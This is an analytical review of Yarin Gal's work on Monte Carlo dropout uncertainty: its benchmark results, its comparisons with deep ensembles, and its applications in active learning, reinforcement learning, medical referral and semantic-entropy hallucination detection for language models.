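Several of the thesis's best-known results concern the average of the passes rather than their spread. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Gal took existing trained networks and replaced standard dropout with the average of 100 passes. The best network's error fell from 7.95% to 7.71%, about 24 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Two other networks improved by 0.16 and 0.05 percentage points. He saw no improvement on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

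Averaging the passes mattered more when dropout followed every convolution layer, which scans an image for local patterns. This version of LeNet performed badly with standard dropout, but with MC dropout the same weights gave the lowest error of any version Gal tried. This supports his view that rescaling the units can be a poor substitute for averaging. The lower error doesn't show that the passes disagree most on the images the network gets wrong.

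Gal also tests a language model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. He reports perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. His model scored 73.4, compared with 78.4 for an earlier model by Zaremba and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from dropping the same units at every step of a sequence and tuning the weight decay, which gave 75.2 with standard dropout at test time. Averaging 1,000 passes accounted for the rest. Perplexity is calculated from the average of the predicted probabilities over those passes, so this result doesn't test their spread either.

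### The challenge from deep ensembles

Gal objected to ensembles of ordinary networks, but suggested fixing them by having each network output a distribution. The uncertainty estimate would then include each network's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between networks.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested a similar method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained five networks from different random starts, each with two outputs, a mean and a variance. The combined variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means. They also trained on inputs slightly altered to increase the loss, but found that this helped only in some cases.

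The ensemble had a better log-likelihood than MC dropout on eight of the ten regression datasets, but dropout had the lower prediction error on eight. On Energy Efficiency, for example, the ensemble's log-likelihood was −1.38 against dropout's −1.99, but its error was 2.09 against 1.66. The ensemble's networks could learn that some inputs are noisier than others, whereas the dropout results assumed the same noise everywhere, so the comparison mixes the benefit of ensembling with that of a learned variance. Dropout networks can learn a variance too, and Gal shows how in the thesis, with an example in which the error band widens only around a few noisy points.

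The classification tests avoid this problem because neither method uses a separate noise term in them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them letters. As they added ensemble members and the same number of dropout passes, the ensemble's entropy on the letters rose much faster than dropout's, and dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The same happened when they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they had fixed the dropout rate at 0.1 after finding 0.5 worse, so a tuned or learned rate might have narrowed the gap.

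### A baseline that had not finished training

Dropout's regression scores were themselves too low. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that one earlier paper had trained its own method to convergence but compared it with dropout results from a version of the test that limited training time. They retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes through the data and chose the dropout rate and noise level on validation data. This table sets their log-likelihoods beside those of the other methods (higher is better):

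| Dataset | PBP | MC dropout, Gal | MC dropout, Mukhoti and colleagues | Ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.41 |
| Concrete Strength | −3.16 | −3.04 | −2.93 | −3.06 |
| Energy Efficiency | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.21 | −1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Naval Propulsion | 3.73 | 3.80 | 4.45 | 5.63 |
| Power Plant | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.79 |
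| Protein Structure | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.83 |
| Red Wine Quality | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.25 | −1.18 |

The ensembles now lead on five of these nine datasets, down from seven, and two of those five leads are 0.04 or less. But the ensembles were trained for only 40 passes through the data, which now gives dropout an advantage in the comparison. We can't tell from these results which method is better on small regression problems.

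In the table Mukhoti and colleagues published, two rivals had better log-likelihoods than dropout on Energy Efficiency, Naval Propulsion and Protein Structure. This contradicts their claim that, wherever dropout was not the best, it was second only to a variant of PBP. Their central point still holds, because longer training and tuning raised dropout's log-likelihood on Energy Efficiency by 0.78, more than seven times its original lead over PBP on Boston Housing.

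### When the data shift

Gal worried mainly about inputs unlike the training data, which small regression problems barely test. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied such inputs on a much larger scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images distorted in 80 ways (16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each). They measured calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

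Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. On mildly distorted images the methods were about equally well calibrated, but on heavily distorted ones ensembles of ten networks did best. Extra size did not explain the advantage, since doubling the filters in the dropout networks brought no improvement at medium or high distortion. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain.

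Dropout tended to beat some alternatives, including temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores until its confidence matches its accuracy on validation data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images but got sharply worse as distortion increased, so good calibration on familiar data gives little assurance of good calibration on unfamiliar data. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the test of digits and letters, most of the methods were highly confident about the letters.

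Crude approximations to the Bayesian posterior may not be the only cause of such failures. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) examined the posterior itself by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks for classifying images and film reviews. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so the team spread the work over 512 specialised processors. The resulting networks outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but they generalised surprisingly poorly when the inputs shifted.

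This weakens the assumption that a closer approximation to the posterior would make networks safer on changed data. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles gave predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did. That complicates Gal's distinction between Bayesian methods and ensembles, which he said could not technically count as approximate inference. Dropout uses a different family of distributions from standard variational inference, so the ranking may not apply to it.

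### Where MC dropout stands now

MC dropout is still commonly used. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) sort current methods into five families and give MC dropout its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) lists it among the three most common methods. However, it is seldom the preferred method. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, calls deep ensembles state of the art, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the earlier comparisons that *VOLTA* (2026) reviews also favour ensembles, including one that tested how well each method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

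*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports an exception. It compared networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten made the better predictions, but it understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, judged by how often the true value fell inside the predicted range. With MC dropout and learned dropout rates, the true value always fell inside the range, and training took a tenth as much computation. This is limited evidence, because ranges that are too wide would also contain every true value, and the test involved one component with two design variables. Still, the result fits the theory, in which learning the dropout rate addresses much of the criticism of a fixed rate.

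Dropout and ensembles can also assign high uncertainty to different predictions. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), which predicts the paths of particles in a flow, dropout gave higher uncertainty than an ensemble in a region where the ensemble's uncertainty was low, and lower uncertainty where the ensemble's was highest.

The main argument for dropout is still that it takes less computation to train and less memory than an ensemble. An ensemble of five needs five training runs and five sets of weights, while a dropout network needs one of each. But dropout can take more computation at prediction time. Gal found that about 20 passes were enough for a clear gain on CIFAR-10 and used 100 for his reported results, whereas an ensemble of five needs only five passes. Dropout may therefore be slower on hardware that cannot run the passes in parallel.

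## The uses: applications and the research that followed

Active learning needs only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. A model trained on a few labelled examples scores a large pool of unlabelled ones by how uncertain it is about each. A person labels the examples with the highest scores, and training starts again on the larger set. Gal had in mind problems such as reading MRI scans, where labelling takes up an expert's time.

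### Choosing which images to label

Gal tested the idea on the MNIST digits with Riashat Islam, a master's student. They started with 20 labelled digits, added 10 at each step and ran every experiment three times. They scored the remaining digits by predictive entropy, variation ratio or mutual information, calculated either from MC dropout or from the single output of standard dropout. Random choice took 90 steps to bring the test error down to 5%. The other methods took fewer:

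| Score | Steps with a single softmax output | Steps with MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 53 | 35 |
| Variation ratio | 76 | 32 |
| Mutual information | 68 | 36 |

Including the first 20 digits, MC dropout needed 340 to 380 labels and random selection needed 920, about 2.5 times as many. In his introduction, Gal cites this experiment as evidence that active learning can cut the data required "by orders of magnitude". The reduction is that large only when compared with labelling all 60,000 training digits, and by that standard random selection also reduces the number of labels by a factor of 65. The counts for MC dropout and random selection exclude a validation set of 5,000 digits.

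Much of the reduction in labels did not depend on dropout. Predictive entropy from a single softmax output needed 550 labels, and MC dropout reduced that by about a third. Mutual information measures disagreement between sampled outputs, so with a single softmax output it should be zero for every digit and useless for ranking. Yet it beat random choice by 22 steps. Gal doesn't explain this. Chance or the way the program broke ties may be responsible, so small differences in the table mean little.

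Gal gave similar figures in a 2017 talk, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, where active learning needed 295 to 355 images to reach 5% error and random choice needed 835. He also compared active learning with semi-supervised methods, which also learn from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 labels, the best dropout score gave an error of 1.64%, while two of the semi-supervised methods achieved 1.32% and 1.53%. By then he and his colleagues had moved on to diagnosing melanoma from images, which was closer to the medical use he wanted.

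### Exploration and control

In reinforcement learning, an agent must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict well. The usual rule, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest predicted value most of the time and a random action otherwise. Gal instead used Thompson sampling, drawing one dropout mask before each action and choosing the action with the highest predicted value in the resulting version of the network. The agent therefore sometimes tries actions whose predicted values vary from mask to mask, but avoids those with low predicted values under every mask.

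He tested this on a simulated agent with nine sensors that moves around a flat area, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for green ones. After a short period of random moves, Thompson sampling took 25 batches of training to earn an average reward above 1, compared with 175 for epsilon-greedy. But Thompson sampling stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal thinks this is because it was still sampling random moves when the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring. This looks like the problem Osband raised, since the dropout rate was fixed at 0.1.

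Stadie and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison on Atari games that were hard for existing methods, and Gal reports their results in full. Thompson sampling scored higher than epsilon-greedy on seven games and lower on six. Over the first 100 rounds of training, it learned faster on eight games and slower on five. It did worse against Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random in proportion to a softmax of their predicted values and gradually becomes less random. Thompson sampling scored higher on four games and lower on eight. Gal suggests that it was still exploring at the end, but it lost by more on learning speed, nine games to three, so late exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

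Gal's most ambitious application is Deep PILCO, which he developed with Rowan McAllister and Carl Rasmussen. The original PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) learns a model of how a physical system behaves and uses it to test controllers in simulation. The model is a Gaussian process, so the simulations include doubt about the model itself, and a controller gains little by exploiting one model's mistakes. Gaussian processes become slow as trials accumulate, however, and Deep PILCO replaces them with a dropout network. It repeats four steps:

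1. Run the current controller on the real system and record what happens.
2. Train the dropout network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Simulate a trial. Draw a set of starting states, called particles, and a dropout mask for each. Move every particle forward one time step, fit a Gaussian to the results, draw new particles from it, and continue to the end of the trial.
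4. Adjust the controller to lower the expected cost of the simulated trials.

Gal found the Gaussian in step 3 crucial. If a controller leads to two very different sets of states, the fitted Gaussian is wide and covers many heavily penalized states between them, so the controller scores badly. He also keeps each mask fixed for the whole simulated trial, so that a simulation can follow a single sampled network. Drawing new particles seems to undo much of this benefit, because a particle's new state no longer depends on the mask paired with it.

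The test was to swing a pendulum upright by pushing the cart it hangs from. Gal writes that Deep PILCO succeeded in most runs within 20 to 25 trials, compared with 6 or 7 for PILCO, but the caption to his graph gives 42 and 5. He estimated from plots in two other papers that recent deep reinforcement learning methods needed about 400 and 2,500 trials. Even at 42 trials, Deep PILCO used roughly a tenth and a sixtieth as many, respectively. Most of this saving may come from learning a model of the system rather than from dropout, because PILCO needed the fewest trials without using dropout, and Gal reports no run of Deep PILCO's network with dropout switched off.

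### What the early users tested

Gal also surveys other researchers' uses of his methods, some of which did not involve the uncertainty estimates. In machine translation, Sennrich and colleagues (2016) adopted only his dropout variant for sequences, which drops the same units at every step. Their network overfitted with ordinary dropout but not with the variant, and their system beat 31 other submissions to a translation competition. The variant also became the default for recurrent networks in the TensorFlow and Keras libraries. Its success is evidence that the theory led to a better training method.

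In medicine, Yang and colleagues (2016) aligned brain scans taken at different times and mapped their model's uncertainty. The uncertainty was high at the front edge of the ventricle and the back of the cortex, where shapes had changed between scans. This pattern is plausible, but Gal doesn't mention any check that the model's errors were larger there.

The driving example comes from a real test, in which Kendall and Cipolla (2016) estimated a car's position from a photograph taken by its front camera. They found that the uncertainty of the estimate correlated with its error. The uncertainty also rose with distance from the training photographs, and was high when other vehicles or pedestrians blocked the view.

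A later experiment by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) came closer to the thesis's argument that a car could warn its driver. They used the uncertainty of self-driving controllers to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead, and found mutual information to be a promising signal, according to the University of Oxford's *Publications* page for Gal's work.

### Did the thesis start a field?

Gal ends the thesis hoping it will "lay the foundations of a new and exciting field". In his blog post, he offers it as an introduction to what people were already calling Bayesian deep learning. Wang and Yeung had used the term more broadly in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning* (April 2016). They wanted deep networks to handle perception and probabilistic graphical models to handle inference, with each improving the other. They considered Bayesian neural networks a related topic.

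The methods had several sources. Gal cites three papers from 2013 and 2014 that had already studied dropout from a Bayesian perspective, and describes the work of Blundell and of Kingma as parallel to his own. The first workshop on Bayesian deep learning took place at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2016. Its programme, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, traces the ideas to the 1990s, and Gal's supervisor gave a keynote there titled *History of Bayesian neural networks*. The 2017 programme cites eleven recent papers as the basis for the revival of these ideas, two of them by Gal and Ghahramani.

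The thesis was one of several founding works. It stood out because anyone with a dropout network could try the method the same day. Gal also helped build the community, and he is listed first among the organisers of the 2019 and 2021 workshops.

### Noise that varies from input to input

The variance formula for MC dropout includes a noise term that is the same for every input, which is a poor assumption for many problems. When a network estimates distance from a photograph, for example, a blank wall provides far less information than a textured street. Near the end of his chapter on experiments, Gal has the network output a noise level for each input along with its prediction. Statisticians call this a heteroscedastic model.

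Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, developed this into a method for labelling every pixel of an image or estimating its depth. For each pixel the network outputs a prediction ŷ and a number s, the logarithm of the noise variance σ². Training minimises the average of

½ exp(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s

The network learns to predict how noisy each pixel is without needing noise labels. Suppose the prediction is off by 2. With a predicted variance σ² of 1 the loss is 2.00, with σ² = 4 it is 1.19, and with σ² = 100 it is 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so predicting high noise reduces the loss where errors are large but increases it where they are small. Pixels with high predicted noise also have less influence on training, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

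With dropout left on, each of T passes returns both numbers, and the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σ σ̂ₜ²

The part in square brackets measures the disagreement between passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average predicted noise, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. For classification, Kendall and Gal add noise of a learned size to the scores before the softmax.

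Their models performed 1% to 3% better than non-Bayesian ones and set new records on benchmarks for both tasks. They credit this gain to the learned noise. They argue that the large datasets common in computer vision already remove most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling noise improves predictions more effectively. Epistemic uncertainty, which Gal's safety argument relies on, improved benchmark scores less. But modelling noise alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. In one street scene, the network failed to mark out a footpath, and the epistemic uncertainty rose there while the aleatoric uncertainty did not.

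### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, including Gal, 2019) introduced a benchmark that tests how well a network's uncertainty estimates identify cases that need a doctor. It extended earlier work by Leibig and colleagues and focused on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The team trained networks on about 35,000 photographs of retinas to detect sight-threatening disease, then simulated a clinic in which the network refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor and diagnoses the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, accuracy on the remaining cases should rise as the clinic refers more patients.

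It did, and MC dropout beat a baseline that used the same trained networks with dropout switched off. Filos and colleagues attribute this to epistemic uncertainty, which the baseline does not capture. Their test of this is indirect because they measured uncertainty by predictive entropy, which with only two classes depends solely on how close the averaged probability is to 0.5. The baseline also ranks patients by closeness to 0.5, but uses one output instead of the average of 100 passes. Disagreement between passes therefore helps only when it changes the average. Ranking patients by mutual information would have tested the value of that disagreement more directly.

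An ensemble of several dropout networks did best at every referral rate. It also did best on photographs from India, which came from different equipment and a different population. A single MC dropout network performed worse on these photographs than on the original ones, in line with the results on distorted images. Filos and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 0.2 and left learning it to future work.

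They also found that some methods with excellent scores on the small regression datasets did worse here than simpler baselines. In *Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), Gal, Li and the workshop's other organisers described an "evaluation crisis", because most papers tested uncertainty only on MNIST and CIFAR. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), a larger set of retina tests, starts from the judgement that existing methods had not proved as reliable in safety-critical work as promised.

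### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state falsehoods fluently. Gal's group at Oxford approached this by repeating a question and measuring how much the answers vary, much as MC dropout repeats an input. The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, solved it in three steps:

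1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to judge whether one implies another.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose ten answers all name Paris, each in different words. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.30. The semantic entropy is 0, because all ten answers have the same meaning. If five answers name Paris, three Lyon and two Marseille, the semantic entropy is about 1.03.

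The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may well change if the question is asked again. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words, for short answers and longer passages alike. Declining to answer when the entropy was high raised accuracy on the remaining questions. The method also works on different models without retraining. It requires several answers for every one the user sees, which Gal told the University of Oxford was "a small price to pay" when reliability matters.

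Semantic entropy has the same aim as the thesis but does not use its theory. The model's weights are fixed and all the variation comes from the random choice of words, so there is no prior, posterior or dropout. Semantic entropy therefore cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model that knows every French city would still produce high semantic entropy when asked to name any one of them.

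The opposite failure is more serious. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method misses mistakes a model makes consistently, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". This resembles the gap that D'Angelo and Henning found in Bayesian inference. The problem also limits the advice in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use, because a model that has learned a wrong dose would pass every time.

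Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian methods are the way to make language models more reliable. In *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) argue that the field's focus on predictive accuracy has led it to neglect uncertainty, active learning and scientific data, and they propose combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), which continues the work on semantic uncertainty, instead links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over declining when unsure. If that is right, changing the reward may help more than putting a distribution over the weights. It would probably also take less computation, given how much Izmailov and colleagues needed for far smaller networks.
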